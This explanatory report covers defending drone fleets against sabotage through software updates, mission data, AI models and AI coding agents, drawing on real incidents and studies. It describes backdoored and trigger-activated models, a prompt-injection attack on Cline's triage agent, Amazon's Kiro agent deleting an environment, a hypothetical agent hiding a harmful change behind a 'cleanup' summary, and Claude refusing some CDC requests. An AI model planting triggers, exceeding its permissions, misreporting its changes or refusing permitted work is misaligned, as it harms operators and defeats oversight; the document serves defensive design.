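The "1001" firmware comes from a volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front. It removes limits on height, distance and no-fly zones from commercial DJI drones and hides them from some detection equipment. The group doesn't publish the firmware. Service centers install it from special laptops, called terminals, that receive updates from the group's servers. Shakirov suggests in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* that this system was meant to keep the firmware from civilians and Ukrainians, but it also made every center depend on the same servers.

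In July 2025, intruders broke into those servers, sent a false message to the terminals and switched the servers off. The developers told hundreds of centers to stop using their terminals, which halted installations. They first called the risk of altered firmware extremely low. They later reported that they had checked the firmware installed during the week before the attack and found no changes.

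| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| More than 400 service centers by August 2024 | The developers |
| 200,000 modified drones by March 2025 | The developers |
| 250,000 modified drones by the end of May 2025 | The developers' service centers |
| About 560 fewer modified drones for each day of the halt | Shakirov's calculation from those claims |

Shakirov considers the totals plausible because they work out to only one or two drones per center per day, though he notes that some experts doubt them. At the rate he gives, a week's halt would have held back about 3,900 drones. The real effect is uncertain. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* called its extent unclear, and its later article, *Ukraine-aligned hackers claim cyberattack on major Russian drone supplier* (2025), described the outage as brief. Nobody had claimed responsibility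 for the attack when Shakirov wrote, but he thought it reasonable to guess that Ukrainian intelligence was behind it.

In a more worrying case in late October 2026, intruders broke into the network of Quantum Systems, a German company that supplies drones to Germany and Ukraine, and put malware on its update server. According to Kommersant's *Хакеры взломали производителя дронов для Бундесвера и ВСУ Quantum Systems* (2026), which cites the Financial Times and Der Spiegel, the intruders disguised the malware as an official update to the flight-planning program for the company's Vector reconnaissance drones. The false update reached servers of the German armed forces and other customers before a check caught it. Germany temporarily grounded all its Quantum Systems drones. WinFuture's *Cyberangriff auf Quantum Systems* (2026) reports that the company says they are ready to fly again.

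The German forces' check worked, which shows why a customer should inspect updates itself before passing them on. But the attackers still grounded the drones for a while, and they targeted planning software rather than the drones' own firmware. A force that can't quickly tell which of its drones are clean has little choice but to ground them all. If the 2,000 example drones could report their software through remote attestation, and a witnessed log listed every approved release, the force might clear most of them within hours.

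### A staged rollout on the example fleet

An update can also disable a fleet without any attacker. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its security software. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file affected 8.5 million machines, or an average of about 109,000 for each minute before it was withdrawn.

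The file required the security software to examine 21 values, but the software supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the program that checked such files also expected 21 values. Earlier tests had accepted anything in the last position, so they never exposed the mismatch.

CrowdStrike already released the software itself in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither protection covered this file, because the company treated it as configuration data rather than code. The drone program should use staged releases for everything that can change how a drone behaves, including mission data and AI models.

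In a staged rollout, a few drones get the update first and the rest wait. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 drones run it for two days. On each day there is a 5% chance per drone that the update misbehaves and somebody notices. That gives 40 drone-days, so the chance of catching the fault is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%.

If nobody notices a problem, the program expands the rollout to 200 drones for two more days. A fault that takes effect immediately will then almost certainly show up before the other 1,800 drones get the update.

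| Type of fault | 20 drones for 2 days | 20 drones for 7 days | 200 drones for 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, with a 5% chance of notice per drone per day | 87% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| Immediate, with a 1% chance of notice per drone per day | 33% | 76% | 98% |
| Waits for a date next month | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Waits for combat, while the test drones are only training | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows matter most for sabotage. Unlike a careless programmer, an insider can choose when a flaw shows itself, and he probably knows how long each stage lasts. Adding drones or days to a trial doesn't help if the trigger never occurs during it. Testers can make some triggers occur, for example by setting a few drones' clocks a year ahead and flying others, with inert warheads, through jamming, but an insider can still choose a trigger that nobody thinks to try.

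He may also know which drones get updates first. If it is always the same 20 drones at a test range, he can make his code behave well on their serial numbers. Choosing the 20 at random would help only a little. If he is targeting one unit's 100 drones, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them is among the 20, but a single drone misbehaving for two days is easy to miss, so the overall chance of noticing is only about 9%.

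The calculation also assumes that each drone has an independent chance of revealing the fault. Twenty drones that fly the same route in the same weather may all fail to show it. Operators have to report odd behavior, and someone has to connect the reports. One unexplained landing looks like bad luck, so the program should decide beforehand how many such landings would stop the rollout.

For an urgent fix, two days may be too long. The 1,980 waiting drones would accumulate 3,960 drone-days with the known flaw. The program could instead give the fix to 80 drones for 12 hours. That is also 40 drone-days of testing, so it would still catch an immediate fault 87% of the time, and the other drones would accumulate only 960 drone-days with the flaw. But a bad fix would initially affect 80 drones instead of 20.

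An intruder on the update server might skip the rollout stages. To prevent this, the key holders should sign the schedule along with the release, and each drone should refuse to install the release before its group's date.

### Holding drones back and asking units for consent

Keeping some drones in reserve on older software is one of the few defenses against a dormant fault. Suppose the program keeps 400 drones on software eight weeks older than the others use. If harmful code makes the other 1,600 land in their first battle, the reserve can still fly, as long as the code was added less than eight weeks earlier. An insider could wait longer than that, but this would give reviewers more time to find the code.

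The reserve also goes without eight weeks of fixes. CIS's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* describes the same drawback for customers who pause CrowdStrike's updates: their protection gradually becomes less effective. The program could build individual fixes for serious flaws on the reserve's old version, but each would have to go through the whole approval process again. The program should also spread the reserve across units. If every unit of 50 drones keeps ten on the old software, no unit loses all its drones to a bad update, although drones with different versions may not work well together.

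Requiring consent from local units has a similar effect. CrowdStrike now lets customers decide when and where its content files go, and a drone unit could do the same through the third signature described earlier. A commander who plans to attack tomorrow could withhold that signature. A bad update also spreads more slowly when units decide separately. If the fleet has 40 units and only four install the update on the first day, it reaches 200 drones before the other units have to decide.

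Busy units may put off updates indefinitely. The program could let them postpone an ordinary update for two weeks and an urgent one for a day, then require a higher commander to approve any further delay. Installing updates automatically at the deadline would be simpler, but an insider could then get a malicious update installed just by waiting.

### Rollback and recall

Withdrawing a bad release from the server protects only the drones that haven't installed it. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but many crashed computers couldn't download anything and had to be repaired by hand. Ten days after the fault, the number of Windows machines online was back to about 99% of its usual level.

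The program should package the previous code under a higher version number and test it before the new release goes out, so that it can go back quickly. It should keep this package out of the targets file until it is needed, so that an insider can't use it to bring back old flaws. The tests should cover the drone's stored settings, since the new software may have converted them into a form the old software can't read. Some updates can't be reversed. According to Shakirov, a drone with the "1001" firmware can't go back to DJI's original.

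A recall takes longer to reach drones that are out of contact. Suppose 1,700 drones connect every day, 200 connect once a week, and 100 are in storage. The recall would reach the first group within a day and the second within a week, but the stored drones would keep the bad release for months. The signed reports in Uptane's design would at least give the program a list of the drones that have it.

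The best place to stop these drones is the ground station, which can withhold the mission from any drone whose attestation report shows a release on the recall list. A ground station that has been cut off will have an old list, so couriers should bring the current one along with spare parts and batteries. Operators cannot recall a one-way attack drone that has launched and lost its link.

The program could also make each release expire unless the drone receives a renewal, say every 30 days. That would eventually stop every forgotten drone, but it would also ground the drones of a unit that the enemy had surrounded for a month. An expired release should therefore produce a warning that the commander can override, with a record of the decision.

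### Misuse of the recall channel

An attacker could use the channel that disables a bad release on 2,000 drones to disable 2,000 working drones. A similar attack hit Viasat, a satellite internet company, on February 24, 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains that an attacker got in through a misconfigured remote-access device and reached the part of the network used to manage customers' modems. The attacker then sent legitimate management commands that overwrote key data in the modems' memory. Large numbers of modems dropped off the network within about 45 minutes.

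Viasat found no evidence that the attacker had altered its firmware or used its update process. *Reviewing the 2022 KA SAT incident and implications for distributed communication environments* attributes some of the disruption to malware called AcidRain, so the attacker may have used the commands to run it. The review also cites reports that the attack significantly affected Ukrainian military communications. In Germany, operators lost remote control of a fifth of Enercon's wind turbines, according to an estimate reported in Aerospace America. A factory reset could restore the modems, but Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because that was quicker for many customers.

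Signature checks on releases are of little use if a separate, less protected command can erase the software. The drone program should therefore protect each recall order according to the harm it could do if misused.

| Order | Harm if an insider misuses it | Suggested approval |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a rollout | Drones miss a fix | One person, but the pause ends after 24 hours unless a second person renews it |
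| Mark a release as suspect | Commanders ground good drones | Two people from different organizations |
| Return to an older release | Known flaws come back | Three of the five key holders |
| Erase or permanently disable a drone | The force loses the drone | No remote command; someone must be at the drone |

Pausing a rollout should be easy because delay is usually the lesser harm, and the first person to see a problem may be a junior operator at night. The other orders need signatures that the drone or ground station checks itself. The false message on the "1001" terminals shows why even a plain notice needs a signature. A unit that receives an unsigned order to stop flying can't tell whether it comes from the program or the enemy.

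Limiting how many drones can return to older software each hour would help too. Suppose the ground stations allow no more than 100 an hour across the fleet, and security staff need two hours to react to a false order. The attacker would reach 200 drones instead of 2,000. A genuine recall would take 20 hours, but commanders can ground the remaining drones by telephone in the meantime.

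## Controlling mission data and AI models

A drone can run the program its approvers signed and still do something none of them approved, because much of its behavior depends on data the program reads. Suppose the flight program reads a settings file to determine what to do when the drone loses its radio link, and an insider changes that setting from HOLD to LAND. All 2,000 drones will now land when they lose the link, but the program's hash stays the same and secure boot passes. Each drone's attestation report also looks normal unless the drone measures the settings file.

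### Files that change what a drone does

| File | Example of a harmful edit | Who can judge the contents |
|---|---|---|
| Threat library (the signals of known radars and weapons) | Labels an enemy radar as friendly | Intelligence and electronic-warfare specialists |
| Target list | Adds a building | Targeting staff and the commander |
| Geographic limits | Moves a boundary by 5 kilometers | The commander and airspace managers |
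| Settings | Changes HOLD to LAND | The drone's engineers |
| Prompt (written instructions to a language model) | Tells the model to leave some reports out of its summary | The staff who use the summaries |
| Model weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) | Makes the model overlook one kind of vehicle | Nobody, by reading them |

Flawed mission data has led to deaths without any sabotage. In March 2003 a US Patriot battery misclassified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile and shot it down near the Iraqi border, killing both crew members. A British inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad for the missiles Iraq was known to have.

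Testing the program doesn't cover every file it may read later. A program with 20 on/off settings has 1,048,576 combinations, and simulating each for one minute would take about two years. A change to the data is therefore a separate release that needs its own approval, signature and staged rollout, as CrowdStrike's faulty configuration file showed.

### The F-35's mission data

The F-35 fighter compares the signals its sensors pick up with mission data files, which help it tell an enemy radar from a friendly one. The Pentagon's operational test office has reported that the jet's combat effectiveness depends on these files. A laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida builds and tests them for US jets, and some partner countries have laboratories there for their own jets.

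In the Air Force's general process for reprogramming electronic-warfare equipment, a specialist center prepares and tests a data change, but the command that operates the aircraft decides whether units should load it. There appears to be no public statement on whether an F-35 checks a digital signature on its mission data, and the Pentagon may well prefer not to publish one.

In March 2025, some European politicians worried that Washington could switch off their F-35s remotely. The Pentagon's F-35 office replied that the jet has no kill switch. But even without a kill switch, if a country stopped receiving new mission data, each year its jets would recognize fewer of the threats they met.

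The drone program can't ask three of its five key holders to sign every target list, since a list may change an hour before launch. The Update Framework lets the targets role delegate particular files to other keys. For example, any two of three operations officers could sign target lists and geographic limits with keys that the drones reject for everything else. The signed flight program should contain outer limits that this data can tighten but never loosen. Target lists should expire within hours, because civilians may enter a building that was empty when the list was signed.

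### What a signature on model weights proves

In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a specification for signing AI models. A model usually consists of several files, and the signature has to cover all of them:

1. The signing tool hashes each file, including the weights and the settings that go with them.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
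3. It signs the manifest and stores the result in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
4. The recipient's tool checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares them with the manifest.

Suppose the weights have the hash 12 and the settings file, which contains HOLD, has the hash 6. The manifest lists both hashes. If someone changes HOLD to LAND, the settings file's hash becomes 31 and the check fails, even though the weights are intact.

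A valid signature proves which key signed a model's files and that the files haven't changed since, but not who trained the model, what data went into it or how it will behave. The specification allows more information about a model to be included, but a signed statement about training data is only as reliable as whoever wrote it.

Engineers often compress a model by rounding its weights to fewer digits so that it fits on a drone's small processor. This changes most of the weights, so the laboratory's signature no longer matches and somebody has to sign the compressed version. Researchers at ETH Zurich showed in 2024 that a language model could behave well before compression and harmfully afterward. The drone program should therefore test and sign the compressed model, since that is the one its drones will run.

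### Why nobody can review weights like source code

A toy model shows what a reviewer would look for. It scores a picture on three features: 4 points for tracks, 3 for a gun barrel, and −8 for a small painted mark. It classifies the picture as a tank if the total is 5 or more. An ordinary tank scores 7, but a tank with the mark scores −1, so the drone ignores it.

Anyone who read those three weights would ask about the −8. But a modest image-recognition model has around 25 million weights, and usually no single weight stands for tracks or a mark. Reading one weight a second without a break would take 289 days and reveal almost nothing about what the model does.

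Reviewers can read the code that trains the model and look through the training data. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 harmful documents were enough to plant a simple behavior in language models of very different sizes. If 250 bad images were also enough in a set of one million, a random sample of 1,000 images would have only a 22% chance of including even one, and the reviewer would still have to recognize it.

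### Retraining a model to check its weights

A second team can check an ordinary program by rebuilding it from source and comparing hashes. This rarely works for an AI model, because a second training run seldom gives identical weights. The team can fix the random starting weights and the order of the data, but rounding is harder to control.

Graphics chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can differ between runs and between chip models, and rounding can make the sum depend on that order. Suppose a chip keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so these tiny differences grow.

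Researchers have made progress on this, at a price:

| Method | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact retraining (Stanford researchers, 2024) | Identical weights on different Nvidia chips, for models with 23 million and 117 million weights | Slower, higher-precision arithmetic, a log of rounding decisions, and a second training run |
| Mathematical proof of training (Kaizen, 2024) | A proof that anyone can check in a fraction of a second without seeing the data | About 15 minutes per training step for a model with 10 million weights |
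| Repeatable answers from a finished model (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) | 1,000 identical answers to one prompt, where the usual software gave 80 different ones | 42 seconds for a test workload that had taken 26 |

At 15 minutes a step, proving a training run of 10,000 steps would take 104 days. Exact retraining looks more practical for the drone program, because a recognition model that fits on a drone is probably about the size the Stanford group handled. The program could require it in the contract and have a second organization do the retraining. For the largest language models, a second run could cost about as much as the first, and there appears to be no public case of an outside party reproducing such a model exactly.

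Having a second team retrain the model would show that nobody had swapped or edited the weights after training, but it would not reveal bad training data, because the second team would train on the same images and get the same planted behavior.

### Searching for planted behavior

Behavior planted in an AI model usually appears only when the input contains a trigger. In 2017, researchers at New York University trained a model to read a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. The model read ordinary signs correctly, so tests without the sticker found nothing wrong.

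Further training doesn't reliably remove such behavior. In January 2024 Anthropic described language models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave 2024, even after standard safety training. When the researchers trained a model against prompts that brought out the bad behavior, it mostly learned to recognize its trigger more precisely. Later that year the company found that a simple measurement of the models' internal activity could predict the bad behavior almost perfectly. But the researchers had planted that behavior, and a skilled attacker's version might be harder to detect this way.

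Whether searchers find a hidden objective in a model depends heavily on what they can access. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send prompts to the model, failed.

In February 2026 Microsoft researchers presented a scanner that can look for planted behavior without the trigger, as long as it has the model's weights. Models with planted behavior tend to memorize the examples used to plant it, so the scanner extracts memorized text and looks for phrases that affect the model's internal activity unusually. It found most of the planted behaviors in the researchers' tests, which covered language models with up to 14 billion weights. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A drone's image-recognition model would need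 a different tool.

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant behavior that no feasible test of its answers will find. For some simple kinds of model, inspecting the weights won't reveal it either.

A clean scan is therefore useful evidence but can't prove a model is safe. The drone program should also limit what a bad model can do. It could require two models, trained by different teams on different data, to agree before a drone attacks. An insider would then have to plant the same trigger in both. If each model independently recognized 90% of real targets, both would recognize only 81%, so the drones would attack fewer of them.

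### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 two US courts considered who can change an AI model after the military has installed it. The model was Anthropic's Claude, which defense and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In early March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, partly on the ground that it could interfere with Claude.

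Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that the department used Claude more like a chatbot and had not connected it to anything that could fire a weapon. Although Claude was not flying drones, a drone program that buys a model from an outside company would face the same question of how to remove it.

The government's technical case began with a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes his warnings that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behavior during military operations, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. In a declaration on March 17, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before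 or during an operation.

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) replies that it has "no back door or remote kill switch" and that its staff cannot log in to a Pentagon system to change a running model. The model is static once installed. Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses it or enforce its usage policy there by technical means. The brief says that Anthropic can influence Claude "only prior to operational deployment."

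According to the California order, Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software and has to train a complete replacement to update it. The department and the cloud provider hosting the replacement each test it before it enters service, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the department's evaluation.

| Possible interference | The government's position | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
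| Shutting off the installed model | Likely, according to Michael on March 17; his next declaration, a week later, dropped the claim | Impossible without access to the department's systems |
| Secretly altering the installed model | At first a central fear; later "not DoW's true concern" | Impossible, because the company can't push changes |
| Supplying a harmful new version | The main risk | The government tests each version before using it |
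| Acting through Anthropic engineers who have security clearances | One of several ways to affect Claude after delivery | Only the department can grant them access, and it oversees their work |

Most of the evidence about access came from Anthropic's staff, especially its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. The government did not rebut it and relied on his description of the testing in its arguments. That makes it strong evidence in a lawsuit, but it isn't the same as an outside engineer inspecting the system.

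### Two courts, two answers

On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found it undisputed that the company has no access to Claude after deployment. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She wrote that many defense suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected, and that nothing in the record explained why the department's tests would be insufficient. The law at issue covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and she saw no basis for suspecting Anthropic of that.

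On September 25 the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority accepted that a supplier could pose a risk without remote access, because the company's training of the model determines how every later version behaves, and the military can't rely forever on a version "trapped in amber." The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, and the majority held that such manipulation requires no bad motive.

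Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deliberate and deceptive acts and does not cover a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Courthouse News.

The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The main disagreement is over the next version of Claude, and neither ruling rests on a finding that Anthropic can change Claude inside a Pentagon network.

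### How much control a supplier keeps

Both sides have a point on that narrower question. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the company cannot shut the model off remotely or change it without the department's knowledge, and the department could keep running an approved copy for as long as it liked. But the copy would fall behind newer models, much as an F-35 does without new mission data, so the department would eventually want a replacement from some supplier.

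The replacement could differ in ways that tests miss. The California order describes evaluators sending Claude prompts that resemble real tasks and comparing the answers with baselines. This method should catch a model that refuses common tasks. But it resembles the method of the team that failed in Anthropic's 2025 exercise, and it would probably miss behavior that appears only after an unusual trigger. The government's fear of a harmful update is therefore technically reasonable.

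This risk is a weak argument for singling out Anthropic, because any supplier's model carries it. The government's reason for treating Anthropic differently was trust. At the May hearing, its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, cited a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic argued that a real saboteur would have accepted the contract quietly instead of objecting in public.

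A supplier's training choices can also hinder a customer unintentionally. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version rather than the one made for national security work. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. A drone program should test for unwanted refusals as well as for sabotage.

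The courts did not need to consider who inside the department or its cloud provider could replace the model. A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on classified networks, told Scientific American that it is "simple to swap out the models." Official approval of a replacement takes far longer, but an insider with the host's access could bypass it. On the example fleet, he could install a different model or edit its prompt without involving the supplier. To prevent this, the computer that loads the model should check the signed manifest every time and require two people to approve any change to it. The program also needs its own copy of the weights and a contractual right to keep using them. If it instead uses a model on the supplier's servers over the internet, the supplier can change or withdraw that model at any time.

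The D.C. designation remains in force and bars the department's contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse's reason was that the full court had reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive branch since 2018.

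## AI agents that write, review or release code

An AI model can change how a drone fleet behaves without running on the drones, by writing or changing their software. AI agents now write a large share of commercial software, and they can also review changes, start builds and submit artifacts for signing. In the example fleet, an agent with a developer's access is an insider that can make hundreds of changes a day.

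### Paragraph 3.6 of the Department of War instruction

The Department of War instruction on mission software encourages AI coding and sets the conditions for it in paragraph 3.6:

- Developers and their teams remain fully accountable for any code that AI generates or modifies.
- AI-generated code counts as unverified input. At a minimum, a human must review and approve AI-generated changes to "security- or safety-critical functionality."
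- All AI-generated code, including scripts and automated tests, must go through "the same or similar" review and security testing as code that people write. The review must look for vulnerabilities, safety implications and subtle bugs before the code enters the codebase.
- Staff may give nonpublic code only to approved AI services that run on the department's own systems.
- Each software effort must keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets it used to generate or test software.

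The instruction doesn't define "security- or safety-critical" or specify who decides whether a change qualifies. It leaves the review process to each military department or agency, and elsewhere it tells leaders to delegate decisions to the lowest practical level. In the drone program, the person who decides whether a change qualifies could be the developer who asked the agent for it.

Developers can easily see that code choosing between landing and holding position is safety-critical, but they may miss less direct effects. For example, if an agent edits a small function that converts meters to feet, the developer may honestly label the edit as routine even though the flight software uses that function to calculate altitude. A safer method is to have the server classify each change by the files it touches and the critical functions that depend on them. Any change the server can't classify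 should count as critical until someone outside the development team decides otherwise. The list of critical functions needs the same protection as the approval rules, since an insider who can remove functions from it can avoid human review.

Paragraph 3.6 doesn't specify who must review the remaining changes. If a program lets an AI reviewer approve routine code from its human developers, it can presumably also let one agent approve another's routine code without any human reading it.

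Even for critical changes, the requirement is weaker than multi-party authorization. A human must approve the change, but that human could be the developer who wrote the agent's instructions, so a malicious employee could get a harmful change through alone.

The rule also depends on knowing which changes came from AI. War on the Rocks argues that nobody along the supply chain records this, and that a ban on AI-generated code would therefore be unenforceable. The record that paragraph 3.6 requires would show that a team used a certain model, but not necessarily which lines it wrote. The drone program can avoid the problem by requiring two human approvals for every critical change, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

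Paragraph 3.6 has no specific rule for agents that approve changes, start builds or request signatures. An earlier code.mil playbook on AI code generation deferred guidance on fully autonomous agents.

### What an agent needs before it can count as a party

Many agents use the account of the developer who started them. The log then records the agent's actions as hers, and the agent has all her permissions.

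The Financial Times reported that in December 2025 Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, deleted and recreated an environment it was working on, which interrupted a cloud service for 13 hours. Staff had treated the agent as an extension of the engineer using it, with the same permissions, and the change hadn't needed a second person's approval. Amazon blamed misconfigured access rather than AI. It then introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

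An agent therefore needs its own identity. *Agent Identity in Codex CLI* (2026) describes a feature for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that would tie every request to one registered agent. A reviewing agent could then confirm which agent produced a change before approving it.

A separate identity for each agent shows which agent acted, but not who controls it. If one developer writes the instructions for two agents, both approvals are effectively hers. The approval system should attribute each agent's vote to whoever sets its model, instructions and credentials, and count that person or team only once.

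The agent's permissions should also be narrow and short-lived. An agent fixing a radio fault might get permission to read the repository and write to one branch for an hour. Someone who stole that permission could use it for at most an hour, rather than up to 90 days with a longer-lived one. Network access should be limited too. OpenAI lets Codex connect to expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

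In February 2026, an attack on Cline, an open-source coding assistant, showed what can happen without such limits. The project used an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports, a job that should not have given it any route to the project's publishing credentials. A security researcher warned that an attacker could use a malicious report to take control of the agent and reach those credentials. Cline began replacing them but left one token working, and an attacker used it to publish an unauthorized version. Users downloaded that version about 4,000 times in eight hours. It installed another AI agent on their computers but did little other harm.

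Finally, an agent should have no power over the approval rules, the logs, its own permissions or the signing keys. On the example fleet, the division might look like this:

| Agent's job | What it may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Write code | Read the source and propose changes on its own branch | Approve a change, or alter the tests that judge its work without human approval |
| Review code | Comment on a change or block it | Edit the code, or replace a required human approver |
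| Release software | Start a build from an approved version and submit the artifact for signing | Hold a key share, change build settings or choose the drones that get the update |

Letting the reviewing agent block changes but not approve them is a useful compromise. If attackers take over the agent, they can't use it to get harmful code into a release. They could still use it to hold up an urgent fix, so two people should be able to override the agent and record their reasons.

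### Why two approvals may come from one source

Two copies of the same model aren't independent approvers, even if they have separate accounts. If the requirement for the drone's lost-link behavior is ambiguous and one copy reads it as LAND instead of HOLD, the other may well do the same. The copies would also share any behavior that someone had planted in the weights, so a trigger that made one write harmful code could make the other approve it.

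Using another company's model to review an AI agent's code helps, but perhaps less than expected. In 2025, Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of many language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about 33% expected by chance. These were exam questions rather than code reviews, but companies train their models on much of the same public code, so their mistakes in code review seem likely to overlap in a similar way.

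An agent and a person who reads only the agent's summary aren't independent either. The agent could change HOLD to LAND in the lost-link code and describe the change as a cleanup. The reviewer would approve it based on that description, and the log would show two parties. This is worse than the shared summary in the earlier reviewer calculation, because here the agent that made the change also writes the summary, and the reviewer can't find anything harmful that it leaves out.

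The drone program can make an AI review more independent by using a different model that a different team controls. It should give that model the requirement and the code, but not the first agent's explanation.

### The review load

Suppose agents raise the drone program's output to 400 changes a day. At 15 minutes each, reading every change once takes 100 reviewer-hours. If each reviewer can concentrate on this work for four hours a day, the program needs 25 reviewers, but it has 12 developers.

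| Review rule | Reviewer-hours a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| One person reads all 400 changes | 100 | 25 |
| Two people read all 400 changes | 200 | 50 |
| One person reads only the 40 critical changes | 10 | 3 |
| Two people read the 40 critical changes, for 30 minutes each | 40 | 10 |

The last two rows assume that a tenth of the changes are critical. The option in the final row is probably best for this team, because it puts the most human attention where a mistake could do the most harm.

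This approach relies heavily on classifying changes correctly, however. If 2% of the 360 daily "routine" changes are actually critical, about seven critical changes a day, or 1,800 over 250 working days, enter the software without a person reading them. Putting the arming software on a separate computer would help, since a misclassified change to the flight software could then do less damage.

The program could also accept fewer changes. Its 12 developers can do 48 hours of review a day, enough to read 192 changes once at 15 minutes each. Managers may not like paying for agents and then limiting their output, but a drone does not need 400 changes a day. The worst choice would be to keep 400 changes a day with only 12 reviewers, which would leave about seven minutes for each change and almost no time for other work.

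### How people approve AI's work

Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission to act. Users may have stopped reading the requests, or most of the requests may have been harmless. In either case, someone who approves nearly every request is poorly prepared to notice one that should be refused.

Claude Code's automatic mode uses a second model to decide which actions need human approval. In an independent test using deliberately ambiguous cases, it let through 81% of the actions that should have gone to a human.

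People look more carefully at finished changes. Watanabe and colleagues examined 567 changes that developers made with Claude Code and submitted to 157 open-source projects. The projects accepted 83.8% of them, compared with 91% of similar changes written by people. Maintainers asked for no revisions to a little over half of the AI changes they accepted.

Careful reviewers can also catch many problems that automated tests miss. In a 2026 study by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-generated changes. After adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR concluded that they would reject about half of the changes that had passed the automated tests. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. The result still suggests that a program shouldn't substitute passing tests for review.

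These studies mostly measured quality, and none of the agents was trying to deceive anyone, so they can't show how often a reviewer would notice deliberate sabotage by an agent. They do suggest that the design of the review matters. The code.mil agent playbook cites a 2025 industry report that found software quality depended on how organizations designed their oversight rather than on how much they used AI.

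### The case for AI reviewers

Human reviewers also miss many flaws, and there are too few reviewers to read every change. An AI reviewer can examine all 400 changes and doesn't get tired.

AI systems are now very good at finding some kinds of flaw:

- In August 2025, DARPA, a Pentagon research agency, held the final of a contest for automated systems that find and repair vulnerabilities. The seven finalists searched 54 million lines of code. They found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that the organizers didn't know about. The average task cost about $152.
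- In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity, although people had been testing that code for many years.
- In 2024, OpenAI trained a model to criticize code and compared it with paid human reviewers. The model caught more bugs, and graders preferred its criticism in 63% of comparisons involving naturally occurring errors. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

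AI review also appears to work in daily use. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that the share of its code changes receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced an AI reviewer. Its engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as wrong. These are the company's own figures for a product it sells at $15 to $25 per review. At $20 per review, reviewing 400 changes a day would cost $8,000, compared with $15,000 for human reviewers who took 100 hours at $150 an hour. Anthropic leaves the decision to approve changes to people.

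The extra comments from AI review tools take time to deal with. Cihan and colleagues studied one such tool at a company in 2024 and found that developers resolved 73.8% of its comments, but the average time to complete a change rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes.

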